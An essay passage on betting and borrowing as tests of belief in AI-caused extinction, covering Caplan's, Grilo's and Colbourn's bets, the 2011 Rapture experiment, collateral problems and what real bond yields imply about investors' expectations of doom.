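Caplan is right that Alice should bring a lot of spending forward at 50%, about $409,000 over the five years. But this helps her only as much as a 3% raise would, and interest, paperwork or worry could easily cancel the gain. Her failure to borrow is therefore weak evidence that she doesn't believe what she claims, and at 10% it's no evidence. An article in Slow Boring, Yglesias's newsletter, complains that AI optimists call everyone with safety concerns a doomer and then wonder why these people don't act as if they were doomed.

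The excuse is much less convincing at 90%. The LessWrong post *You can't really bet on doom* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom on a computer science professor who told a festival audience that there was a 99% chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years or so. When Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, the professor avoided answering. If he believed the 99% figure, he would expect to repay only 2.6 cents for each dollar he borrowed on a ten-year loan at 10% a year after inflation. It is hard to believe he would have no use for the money.

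Many pessimists would rather prevent doom than enjoy themselves before it happens. Grilo has suggested asking them whether they are trying to borrow in order to donate more to reducing AI risk. This is a better question than Caplan's, because extra money doesn't lose its value to a charity as it would to Alice. One person replied that there were already too few worthwhile projects to give to, and that they had taken a six-figure pay cut in 2022 to work on the problem. A pay cut of that size, which Caplan's test leaves out, is much stronger evidence of belief than a $250 bet.

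Other defenses concern what happens if the pessimist is wrong about doom or expects it too soon. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, points out that people who spend a loan lose the means to repay it, unless they borrow only a little against future wages. Mowshowitz asks what a borrower plans to do if the debt falls due in 2033 and the world hasn't ended. If she plans to repay, she has to prepare now, so she hasn't gained much. He makes an exception for mortgages.

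Mowshowitz also thinks that even Yudkowsky's view doesn't justify much debt. He summarizes that view as near-certain death from an AI that could come very soon or as late as 2050. If that death were equally likely to come in any of the next 25 years, there would be about a 60% chance that everyone was still alive when a ten-year loan came due. These are good reasons for a sincere pessimist to avoid ruinous debt, but they don't explain having no extra debt at all.

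*You can't really bet on doom* argues mainly that living as if doom were near would damage a pessimist's reputation. A campaigner who has spent his pension on a last spree will not persuade a policymaker to take him seriously. That may explain why pessimists don't advertise their borrowing, but they could take out a second mortgage fairly privately. The post also notes that people who know they are dying change their spending surprisingly little, so someone can sincerely expect to die and still behave normally. The comparison is imperfect, because a dying person may want to leave money to their children, and human extinction removes that reason to save.

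Finally, some pessimists say that they plan for the futures in which they survive. When Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong's readers *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, one answered that a person with an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%. Card players call this playing to your outs. Another example from the Effective Altruism Forum shows how this reasoning can change whether a deal looks profitable. A woman has a $1.5 million vacation home, and there is a 50% chance that the Earth will explode tomorrow. A buyer offers her $1 million today in exchange for the home the day after tomorrow. She gets $1 million for certain and gives up something worth $750,000 on average, so she seems to gain $250,000. But if the world ends, she dies whether or not she accepts, and if it doesn't, she has lost $500,000, which looks like an average loss of $250,000.

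The two answers differ because the first assumes she can enjoy the million dollars in a day. She probably can't, so she should keep the house. A pessimist who expects doom in ten years has much longer to enjoy the money, so planning for the chance that she survives means keeping some of it back but doesn't justify changing nothing. Alice's best plan at 50% already leaves her $91,000 a year if she survives.

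### What believers in the Rapture did with $5

People's debts and retirement accounts reflect their patience, prudence and family as well as their belief in doom. In 2011 four economists had a rare chance to separate belief from these other influences. Harold Camping, the president of the Christian radio network Family Radio, had announced that the Rapture would come on May 21. He said God would take the saved to heaven, leave everyone else to five months of horror on Earth, and destroy all creation on October 21. If he was right, money would be useless to everyone after May 21. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars publicizing the date.

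For *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on Sundays May 8 and 15. On the Saturday in between, they set one up outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Judgment Day and describe it in very similar terms, but they believe that nobody can know the date.

Participants received $5 for taking part, then chose privately between another $5 that day and a larger sum in four weeks, after the predicted Rapture. They looked at a picture of 50 balls, each marked with an amount from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. The smallest amount a person circled was their cutoff.

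The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. Some participants, chosen at random, needed one coin to land heads, a 50% chance. The others needed four heads in a row, a 6% chance. If the choice counted, the researchers drew a ball marked with a dollar amount. Participants who had circled that amount got a check for it, dated four weeks ahead, and the rest got a $5 check at once. Because the ball set the sum, nobody could gain by exaggerating. If someone who would settle for $20 held out for $100, they could end up with $5 when a ball marked $50 came out.

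The researchers left four people out of the Family Radio group: a mother and daughter who had discussed the experiment, and two people who were only observers. Of the remaining 23 believers, 22 had cutoffs of $500 or more, and one had a cutoff of $200. Among the 29 Adventists, the median cutoff was $7 and the average was about $20.

The comparison allows a simple calculation. Let *q* be a believer's probability that the Rapture will come on schedule, and *d* the value today of a dollar that will certainly arrive, and still be worth having, in four weeks. A person with a cutoff of *v* dollars is indifferent between $5 now and *v* later, so

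5 = *d*(1 − *q*)*v*.

One equation can't give both *d* and *q*, which is Hanson's objection again. The Adventists supply the missing number. If they put no weight on May 21, their median cutoff of $7 gives *d* = 5/7. If the believers were equally patient, their median of $500 gives

*q* = 1 − 7/500 = 98.6%.

This is a lower bound because the sheet stopped at $500 and because a person who dislikes risk would have a lower cutoff at the same level of belief.

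Without the Adventists, the result would be much harder to interpret, because the believers might have misunderstood the task, distrusted strangers who promised to pay them later, or been extremely impatient. The Adventists' own choices show how large such effects can be. They asked for $7 in four weeks in place of $5 now, which is 40% interest a month. If that came only from a belief in doom, it would imply a 29% chance of the world ending within four weeks, which they did not believe.

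The researchers varied the chance that the choice would count to see whether belief weakens when it becomes more expensive. This made no significant difference in either group. Going by the balls on the sheet, a believer who turned down all the later sums gave up about $37 on average with a 50% chance and less than $5 with a 6% chance. Both amounts are small, and the researchers accept that a larger sample or bigger prizes might have shown an effect. Ethics rules for research on people kept them from offering more.

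The result still counts against a theory of Caplan's. On April 20, 2026, the day before he announced the bet with Colbourn, Caplan reposted a 2005 debate speech arguing that people keep wildly irrational religious beliefs because those beliefs usually have few practical consequences for them, and that the overwhelming majority face the facts when the consequences become serious. Camping's followers didn't do so for $500, and several told the researchers that they had made real financial decisions because of the prophecy. News reports described others who had spent their savings or wound down their businesses. Only about half of the people the researchers approached agreed to take part, and some who refused thought it was too much like gambling. Those people were probably stricter believers, so the sample is unlikely to have exaggerated the group's faith.

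The believers were sincere, but they were wrong and slow to change their minds. The researchers went through 1,538 messages on an online board for the prophecy's followers. A few hours after the Rapture was due to begin, the moderator suggested that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the theory had ignored daylight saving time. New dates kept appearing until May 23, when Camping declared that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place.

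### Why nobody has a comparison group for AI

The method works so well here because the believers were nearly certain and had an exact date. The two groups' median cutoffs differed by a factor of about 70, far more than a difference in patience could plausibly explain. Most AI pessimists are less certain and have no exact date. Suppose one of them thinks in December 2026 that there is a 20% chance of doom by 2030, spread evenly over the period. Her chance of doom in the next four weeks is about half a percent. If she were otherwise like the median Adventist, she would want less than four cents more than the Adventist's $7.

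A researcher could offer payments in 2030 instead. If someone with no fear of doom wanted $150 in 2030 in return for $100 now, an equally patient person with a 20% probability of doom would want $187.50. But ordinary differences between people could easily produce a gap of that size. Among the Adventists, who all answered the same question, the average cutoff was nearly three times the median.

It's also hard to choose a comparison group for AI pessimists that would serve as the Adventists did. Skeptics like Caplan, who expect AI to resemble earlier technologies, may differ from pessimists in age, income and attitude to saving as well as in their fear of extinction. The people most like the pessimists are those who also expect superhuman AI soon but think it will go well. Many of them expect it to make everyone rich, and someone who expects to be rich in 2030 has little reason to give up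 $100 now for $150 then. iter.ca therefore counts a utopia in which money no longer matters as a kind of "doom", since in either case the lender isn't repaid or doesn't care. Comparing pessimists with these optimists would hide much of the pessimists' fear, because both groups would ask for large sums in 2030.

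## Making sure the pessimist can repay

The calculations so far are correct only if a pessimist who turns out to be wrong repays the optimist. But someone who sincerely expects the world to end by 2030 has no reason to save money for later, so she may spend everything she has, including what the optimist gave her. If humanity survives, she may then be unable to repay.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 gold proposal used the lawyers' term "judgment proof" for someone who owns too little to be worth suing. Bankruptcy could wipe out the debt, so the winner might get nothing even if the loser later earned plenty. In the LessWrong thread *Betting on bad futures*, one user said that believing in doom next year is evidence that a person is a bad credit risk.

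This argument is strongest against pessimists who are certain of doom. Alice, the forecaster with $5 million in the earlier example, would still keep $53,000 a year for afterwards if she put the chance of doom at 90%. She could pay a modest bet from that, and most people could also go back to work. But the surer a pessimist is of doom, the riskier she is to lend to, so an optimist who wants to be repaid should look for an opponent with some doubts.

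### Grilo's €10,000

Vasco Grilo had to decide how far to trust Greg Colbourn with a substantial sum. Grilo's post *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (June 4, 2024) says that he had sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In return, if Colbourn or any of his heirs are still alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024.

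The payment is due in January 2028. Grilo will decide the month before whether it goes to him or to a charity, and if he has died, it goes to the last charity he named. When he wrote the post, that was The Humane League, an animal-welfare group. The repayment clause doesn't mention AI. Read literally, it would cancel the debt if Colbourn and all his heirs died in a plane crash, just as it would if humanity went extinct.

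Grilo had given most of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think that helping animals was a better use of money, and he saw the bet as a way to give more to animals later. He keeps his savings in a global share fund, and global shares returned about 5% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2022. At that rate €10,000 would have become about €12,000 by January 2028, so he needed to expect to receive at least 60% of the €20,000 for the bet to match investing. He expected 90%, based on what he knew of Colbourn and on information Colbourn had shared.

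He estimated the extra money for charity at about $8,700, which is the gain over the €10,000 he gave away. Compared with what his fund would have earned, the gain is only about €6,000.

It is harder to infer a probability of doom from Colbourn's bet. He said there was about a 50% chance that doom would spare him from repaying, which is slightly above the bet's break-even probability of 46% at a 2% discount rate. But he also thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice as much given in 2028. Since he had to repay only double, that belief would have justified the bet even if he thought doom was impossible. Either belief was reason enough to bet, so we can't tell from the bet alone whether he really thought doom was that likely.

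One commenter pointed out that Colbourn could have donated €10,000 of his own, and that if he couldn't afford to, Grilo should worry about whether he could afford €20,000 four years later. Colbourn preferred a bet mainly for the signal it sent, but he mentioned elsewhere in the discussion that he had significant investments. He expected them to more than double if humanity survived, which he thought would require only that one in ten of his start-ups do very well or that the price of cryptocurrency double again. In the worst case he could sell a house that he rents out. Grilo's repayment may therefore depend partly on how start-ups and cryptocurrency perform.

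### Caplan's $250

Colbourn said in 2024 that he had tried without success to interest Caplan in a similar bet. In April 2026 the two agreed on their $250 bet, which runs to the start of 2030.

With *S* at $250, *R* at $500, *T* at 3.7 years and a discount rate of 2%, the break-even probability is

1 − (250/500) × 1.02^3.7 ≈ 46%.

The same formula gave 35% for Yudkowsky in 2017, but his bet covered 13 years and Colbourn's covers less than four. If the risk were the same every year, Yudkowsky's terms would break even at about 3% a year and Colbourn's at about 15%.

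Caplan called the later bet a much better deal for him than the first. He also argued that pessimists should now be more confident of beating him, because AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected. Both claims can be true because the two sides disagree about how likely doom is.

### What distrust does to the optimist's return

Counterparty risk is the chance that the other side of a bet cannot or will not pay. Let *f* be the optimist's estimate of that chance if humanity survives, and suppose that a pessimist who defaults pays nothing at all. If the optimist could otherwise earn a real return of *i* a year, he should take the bet only if

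(1 − *f*) × *R* > *S*(1 + *i*)^*T*,

so *f* has to be below 1 − (*S*/*R*)(1 + *i*)^*T*. This is the pessimist's break-even formula again, with the optimist's rate of return in place of her discount rate. It has the same form because doom and default both cancel the debt. At a rate of 2%, a pessimist needs at least a 46% chance of doom to accept Colbourn's terms, and an optimist can put up with as much as a 46% chance of default.

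The table gives the average yearly return, after inflation, on each of Caplan's bets. The figures assume that humanity survives.

| Chance that the pessimist doesn't pay | 2017 bet with Yudkowsky | 2026 bet with Colbourn |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 20.6% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 17.2% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 13.5% |
| 30% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| 40% | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

If Caplan could have earned 5% a year in Grilo's share fund, even a 6% chance that Yudkowsky wouldn't pay would have made the 2017 bet a worse investment than the fund. His 2026 bet with Colbourn would have matched the fund even if he had put the chance of default at 40%. Those terms would suit an optimist who had that much doubt about being repaid, though Caplan doesn't seem to distrust Colbourn to that extent.

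This makes the odds even harder to read. An optimist who worries about default will ask for a bigger repayment, and someone who sees only the odds may think the pessimist is more afraid of doom than he is. Garett Jones's two prices, $2 with collateral and perhaps $4 without, are worth the same on average to someone who thinks the unsecured $4 has a 50% chance of never being paid. Raising the price only helps up to a point, because a larger debt is harder to repay.

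### Why full collateral defeats the purpose

The pessimist could be required to put the repayment in escrow, where a third party holds it until the bet is over. But this can leave her with less to spend before the end of the world than if she hadn't bet. Suppose she has €20,000 in savings and accepts €10,000 on Grilo's terms, but has to put the whole €20,000 repayment in escrow. She can then spend only €10,000 before the end of the world, instead of the €20,000 she could have spent without the bet.

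The pessimist could also have spent €10,000 of her savings without betting and invested the rest. If the world ended, she would be no worse off than with the bet. If it survived, she would have about €12,000 at a 5% return, while the bet would leave her with the interest on the money in escrow, about €4,000. So with full escrow, the bet leaves her with less money if humanity survives and gains her nothing if it doesn't. An ordinary bet on extinction has the same problem, which paying her in advance was supposed to avoid.

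Commenters under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* said that Yudkowsky had made much the same objection to Colbourn. Colbourn replied that he would get any excess collateral back, and that he planned to keep about half his money for the long term anyway, since he thought he had a 50% chance of surviving. But he would still do better without the bet. If he has €20,000 he planned to keep, he can donate half and keep the other half, rather than lock up all of it and lose it if he survives.

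Partial collateral is a compromise. Suppose the pessimist locks up *K*, which earns interest at her discount rate *r* and counts towards the repayment. She then has only *S* − *K* more to spend now, and her break-even probability rises to

*p* = 1 − (*S* − *K*)/(*R*/(1 + *r*)^*T* − *K*).

On Grilo's terms, with *r* at 2%, that gives the following results.

| Money locked up | Extra money to spend now | Break-even probability of doom |
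|---|---|---|
| nothing | €10,000 | 46% |
| €2,500 | €7,500 | 53% |
| €5,000 | €5,000 | 63% |
| €7,500 | €2,500 | 77% |
| €10,000 | nothing | 100% |

If the pessimist puts up €10,000 as collateral, she has nothing extra to spend, so she should refuse the bet unless she is certain of doom. That collateral guarantees the optimist only roughly what he paid, without his winnings. A pessimist with any doubt therefore can't profitably guarantee him even that much, as long as the collateral is money she could otherwise spend.

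### Houses and cryptocurrency

A house is different because she can use it while it serves as collateral. Jones thought people could, with some work, write his policies up to their net worth. One of his readers on Econlib (2012) objected that anyone with that much property could sell it and spend the proceeds. Another, gwern, answered that a person with a mortgage has both the house and the money.

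Whether that beats selling depends on the terms. Suppose the owner of a $200,000 house accepts $100,000 now and agrees to hand over the house in 3.7 years if the world survives. If she instead sold it and rented a similar one for 5% of its value a year, she would pay $37,000 in rent and have $163,000 left to spend. Either way, she would end up without a house. She would do better to sell unless rent cost more than about 13.5% of the house's value each year, which is far above normal. So a house is poor collateral for a bet that requires repaying double in under four years, though it is good collateral for an ordinary mortgage.

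The law is also a problem. Colbourn offered to draw up a contract with his rental house as collateral, but somebody who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court probably wouldn't enforce it. Another person warned him that a court might see the bet as a home loan, which is subject to strict paperwork rules and may be illegal if the interest is too high. Even a lender with a valid claim on a house can find it difficult to force a sale.

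Colbourn also considered smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency and release it automatically when a condition is met. They don't require a court, but both sides have to trust the code. The price of the collateral can also collapse. To guarantee €20,000 after a 50% fall, he would have to lock up €40,000, four times what he received. He would get the surplus back if the world survived, but he couldn't use it until then.

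### Heirs, instalments and deeds

Both Colbourn's promise to Grilo and the 2017 terms with Yudkowsky make heirs responsible for the debt. This protects the optimist if the pessimist dies in some ordinary way, and it costs the pessimist nothing while he lives. But it doesn't help if the pessimist has spent everything, because there will be no estate to collect from. It may also burden relatives who never shared his views.

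Extra time would be more useful to a pessimist who has spent her savings but can still earn. One suggestion on LessWrong is to settle the bet on the agreed date but let her pay a year later. She could then spend all her savings by the date she fears and use the extra year to earn what she owes. The optimist would give up a year of interest and risk not being repaid if she can't find work.

Another arrangement splits the repayment in two. In March 2025 an Effective Altruism Forum user, bruce (2025), in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, announced a $5,000 donation to PauseAI US. Colbourn promised to give bruce, or a charity of bruce's choice, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation. Each payment is due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive at the time. Because of that threshold, Colbourn would owe bruce nothing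 if a catastrophe left 500 million people alive, but he would still owe Caplan $500.

The instalments limit how much bruce can lose. There seems to be no public report of whether Colbourn made the July payment, but if he did, bruce has already recovered more than 60% of the donation. All of Grilo's €10,000 is at risk until 2028. If Colbourn missed a payment to bruce, Grilo would also know well before his own repayment is due that he might not get it.

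As bruce noted, repaying a total of $7,500 for $5,000 gives less favorable odds than Grilo's bet. But the money comes back sooner, and the real interest rate is about 21% a year, almost the same as in Colbourn's bets with Grilo and Caplan. The similar rates look more like the going rate for lending to Colbourn than three separate estimates of the chance of doom.

The deed's main purpose was to make the promise easier to enforce. A deed is a formal document that can bind somebody to make a gift, so the two sides don't have to call their arrangement a wager. bruce published a template for others to copy, but warned that using it didn't guarantee the promise would be enforceable.

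### Donations and reputation

Colbourn thought paying in donations made trust much easier. For Grilo, sending the money to PauseAI felt like making a large donation, which he was used to, and was easier to explain to his family. Grilo also took Colbourn's altruism as a sign that he would repay. Someone who wants money to prevent a catastrophe is probably more likely to repay it than someone who wants a last holiday.

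Colbourn owes €20,000 but never had the €10,000, because it was donated. A pessimist who keeps the money can save some of it in case she is wrong, but Colbourn has to find the entire repayment elsewhere. Altruism also gives him a reason to default. One commenter argued that someone who thinks humanity is nearly doomed should spend the repayment on preventing doom and worry about his reputation later, in the unlikely event that he survives.

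Grilo had considered this. He expected the world to look about as risky in 2028 as in 2024, so he didn't think Colbourn would become much more worried and default for that reason. But Colbourn could default without becoming more worried. In 2024 he thought €10,000 for PauseAI was worth more than €20,000 four years later. If he feels the same urgency in January 2028, he may prefer to send PauseAI the €20,000 he owes Grilo.

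The pessimist's word should keep him from defaulting. Colbourn said that he valued his reputation more than the money, and that he wouldn't default even if he thought doom was more than 90% likely. He blames the danger of AI on people who damage the commons for short-term gain. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* also relies on reputation without escrow, but none of its parties has to expect the world to end in order to win. A reputation is worth most to someone who expects to need it for a long time, so a pessimist who responds to a missed date by moving doom back two years, as Camping's followers moved the Rapture, has less reason to protect his than one who admits he was wrong.

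Colbourn would rather bet against people who want faster AI development and dismiss the danger, because he thinks that would send a stronger signal than betting against fellow altruists. But those opponents have less reason to trust him. He has offered to bet up to $250,000, and several Forum users offered to accept, one for as much as six figures and another for up to $10,000 if a building or something similar secured the debt. He wrote that guaranteeing the payout was proving difficult. Grilo, who shared many of his concerns and could check his finances, risked €10,000, while Caplan, who scoffs at the whole idea, risked $250.

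## What bond markets imply about AI extinction

Hanson objected in 2007 that bets on the apocalypse would reveal only interest rates. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested using interest rates to infer what investors expect from AI. The interest rate on government bonds depends on everyone who saves or borrows, whereas a bet with Caplan depends on the circumstances of one pessimist. The three argued that if investors expected advanced AI soon, long-term real interest rates would be high, whether investors thought the AI would kill everyone or make everyone rich.

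### Why fear of extinction should raise interest rates

People who expect humanity to die out next year have no reason to save. They would rather spend what they have and borrow more, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to find lenders. People who expect to be much richer next year also have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then.

If Caplan would have saved the money anyway, his fear of doom made no difference to his bet. But people across the economy can respond to such fear by spending more, so it should affect the interest rate.

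Economists write the relation as a formula called the Ramsey rule. Chow and colleagues count the risk of extinction as part of impatience, but it is clearer to separate the two:

*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *σg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *m* is the yearly risk of extinction and *g* is the yearly growth people expect in their consumption. The symbol *σ* measures how much they dislike being poor now and rich later. If *σ* is 1, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds a point to the interest rate.

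Suppose impatience is 1%, expected growth is 1% and nobody fears extinction. The real interest rate is then 2%. If everybody comes to believe in a 2% yearly risk of extinction, the rate rises to 4%, because someone who lends for a year has only a 98% chance of being alive to spend the repayment. The value today of a promise of $100 in 30 years falls from about $55 to about $31, or by 44%. That is close to the chance that nobody will be alive to collect the $100, since a 2% yearly risk adds up to 45% over 30 years.

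Explosive growth could have a much bigger effect on interest rates. In the essay's example, a jump in yearly growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. Since either expectation would raise rates, we couldn't tell from high rates whether investors expected explosive growth or extinction, but low rates should be evidence against both.

### Low rates at the end of 2022

At the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, the US government could borrow for 10 or 30 years at about 1.6% above inflation. Both real rates had been below zero that March. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year bond with a real interest rate of −2.4%. Buyers who held it until 2071 would get back only about 30% of the purchasing power they had invested.

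These figures come from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. Earlier researchers mostly used the rates on ordinary bonds and subtracted their own estimates of expected inflation, which are easy to get wrong. Chow and colleagues compared the rates on inflation-linked bonds in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years, and found that higher rates tended to come before faster growth. Taken at face value, the American rate at the end of 2022 pointed to growth of about 2.6% a year over the next decade.

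They admitted that this was weak evidence, since the periods overlapped and the four economies tend to grow together. A later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), added surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. Countries where forecasters expected faster growth over the next ten years had higher real interest rates, and when forecasters raised their expectations, rates tended to rise too. This is better evidence, but it concerns ordinary differences in growth, and nobody has data on how bond markets behave when investors expect growth of 30%.

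The evidence on extinction is much thinner, because no bond market has ever priced in a widely expected extinction. The essay's closest evidence was studies of people who learned something about their own lifespans. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies suggest that people plan differently when they expect to die sooner, as Camping's followers did, but they are weak evidence that investors would respond to a danger most of them have never thought about.

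Chow and colleagues thought rates were low either because advanced AI was unlikely to arrive within 30 to 50 years or because the market was badly wrong. They found the first explanation reasonable, since investors with billions at stake are usually hard to outguess. Anyone who believed the second could borrow cheaply and spend the money on good causes, or bet that rates would rise. The essay estimated that such a mistake would leave at least $1 trillion to be made in the US government bond market alone.

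### How far rates have risen since

The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2, 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), and the 30-year yield was about 2.95% in late September (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). Both are about 1.3 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022. If fear of extinction explained the whole rise, investors would have raised their estimate of the yearly risk by about 1.3 percentage points, which comes to roughly a one-in-three chance over 30 years.

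Rising bond yields have more ordinary explanations. A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank told Reuters that investors may expect AI to make the economy much more productive (Yasmin 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). Robertson, also writing for Reuters, pointed to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments (2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). More borrowing raises interest rates even if expectations about the future stay the same.

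The economist Robin Brooks blames government deficits for the rise in yields. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he found that yields hardly moved in early November 2026, when AI shares fell sharply on worries about regulation and permits for data centers. He reasoned that yields should have fallen too if hopes for AI, or borrowing to pay for it, had been pushing them up. One week is weak evidence, but it counts against attributing the whole rise to AI. None of these explanations involves extinction.

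### What happened when new models came out

One way to separate AI's effect on bond yields from other influences is to look at dates when investors learned something about AI. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that US bond yields fell around the release of major AI models. The July 2026 version, titled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

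Some yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, starting before the release, and were still lower six weeks after it. To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, a fall as large as the real one would be unusual over the three weeks on either side of the release (*p* = 0.04), but less so over six weeks (*p* = 0.13).

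They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The forecast date for general AI moved earlier near the time of 17 of the releases and later near the time of 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group and did not change significantly around the second. Bond investors therefore seem to respond to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from what Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's theory predicts.

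In a simple economic model, each release would have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited plenty) by about 0.1 points. If new AI models had been frightening investors, yields should have risen. Perhaps the releases reassured them, but across 30 releases the drop in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome adds up to 2.9 points. The 10-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, too low to have reflected that much fear beforehand.

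Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether changing fears of extinction could be the only cause. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same day are equally worthless if everyone is dead by then, so fear of extinction should lower both prices in the same proportion. But around the releases, long-term ordinary bonds gained value compared with inflation-linked ones, so investors must also have changed their minds about something else, possibly inflation.

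The estimated effect is so large that it is hard to believe. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, noted that the original estimates imply that a few releases in 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when yields averaged about 4.25%. He also found that yields rose around the release of models that anyone can download. There are several theories of why good news about AI might lower yields. In one, by Kung, Lustig and Paron, faster growth would make the US government's debts safer (The Two Cents, *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*). Andrews and Farboodi found no matching change in the cost of insurance against a US default, which is some evidence against this theory.

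### Why expected growth might not raise rates

The falls are less surprising if the link between growth and interest rates is weaker than the Ramsey rule suggests. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, reported one such objection from Nicholas Decker in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* in January 2025. Decker pointed out that growth can mean more of the same goods or better goods. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If a dollar will buy far more enjoyment in 2040 than it does today, people might want to save more for 2040, and interest rates would fall.

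Chow and colleagues had accepted this as a possible exception, along with the case in which people care only about being richer than their neighbors. In both cases, though, fear of extinction would still raise interest rates, because people who might not survive have less reason to save for better televisions. Decker's objection weakens low rates as evidence against an AI boom, but not as evidence against widespread fear of doom.

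Maresca (2025) changed a different assumption in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In his model, AI eventually takes over all human work, and workers' former wages go to whoever controls the AI. A household's share depends on how much capital it owns when the AI arrives, so each household saves more to get ahead of the others. Because they all do this, none gets ahead, and all have less to spend in the meantime.

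In this model, interest rates rise even though more saving would normally push them down. Owning capital brings a claim on future AI as well as the usual return, while a bond brings only interest, so bonds have to pay much more to compete. If AI is shared out in proportion to wealth, one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. The actual two-year US yield was far lower in early December 2026, at 4.86% before subtracting inflation. Investors either don't expect such an AI soon or don't expect wealth to decide who controls it.

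Maresca then reached nearly the opposite conclusion in another paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains could go to people who own risky assets, while people who buy safe bonds become poorer and more anxious to save. Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". If models of an AI boom can produce rates of both 16% and nearly zero, a rate of 3% isn't much of a guide to whether investors expect a boom. Neither result is about extinction, which the 2025 model leaves out.

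### Should pessimists short the market?

Cowen liked the original essay enough to post an excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023). He has also challenged pessimists by asking whether they are short the market, meaning they have sold borrowed shares or bonds in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. If they know something other investors don't, they should be able to profit from it.

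The best reply is that a short sale is a bet on extinction, with the same fault as other such bets. Suppose a pessimist is sure there is a 2% yearly risk of extinction that everyone else ignores. She borrows a 30-year bond and sells it for $55. If other investors come to share her fear, the price drops to $31 and she makes $24. If they never do, she makes roughly nothing, whether or not extinction happens. She needs other investors to become frightened early enough for her to enjoy the money.

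Whether investors are likely to become frightened in time for a pessimist to sell depends on how she expects doom to come. If Yudkowsky is right that AI could surpass humans within days, they may never get the chance. But a pessimist who expects years of worsening accidents and warnings should expect investors to notice, so she has a much weaker excuse for not betting. I think Cowen's challenge to bet works against her.

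The market she shorts also matters, because shares in AI companies could soar until the last day. The S&P 500 rose from about 3,840 at the end of 2022 to about 7,290 in early December 2026, according to the prices shown with *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026). Someone who shorted $100 of American shares at the end of 2022 would have lost about $90. Someone who took the essay's advice and bet on rising real rates would have done well, since a 30-year inflation-linked bond with a single payment at the end would have lost roughly a quarter of its real value by September 2026. This is some evidence for the second reading, that the market was wrong in 2022, though deficits may have caused most of the rise in real rates.

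### What a rate of 2.9% can rule out

Rich investors affect bond prices much more than poor ones. Chow and colleagues suggest thinking of the interest rate, roughly, as an average of investors' views weighted by their wealth. The table uses that idea and assumes, as in the earlier example, that impatience and growth add 2 percentage points to the real rate.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | 10-year real rate if all investors believe it | Rate if investors with a tenth of all wealth believe it |
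|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 28.4% | 3.0% |

The actual rate of 2.9% is a strong reason to doubt that investors in general put the chance of extinction within ten years at 20% or more. If they did, they would have to be extraordinarily patient or expect the economy to shrink. The rate cannot be used to tell a 1% chance from zero, although a 1% chance of everyone dying would matter enormously. The two would differ by only 0.1 points in the rate, too little to detect among ordinary market movements. The 10-year real yield rose by 0.29 points between November 6 and 16, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

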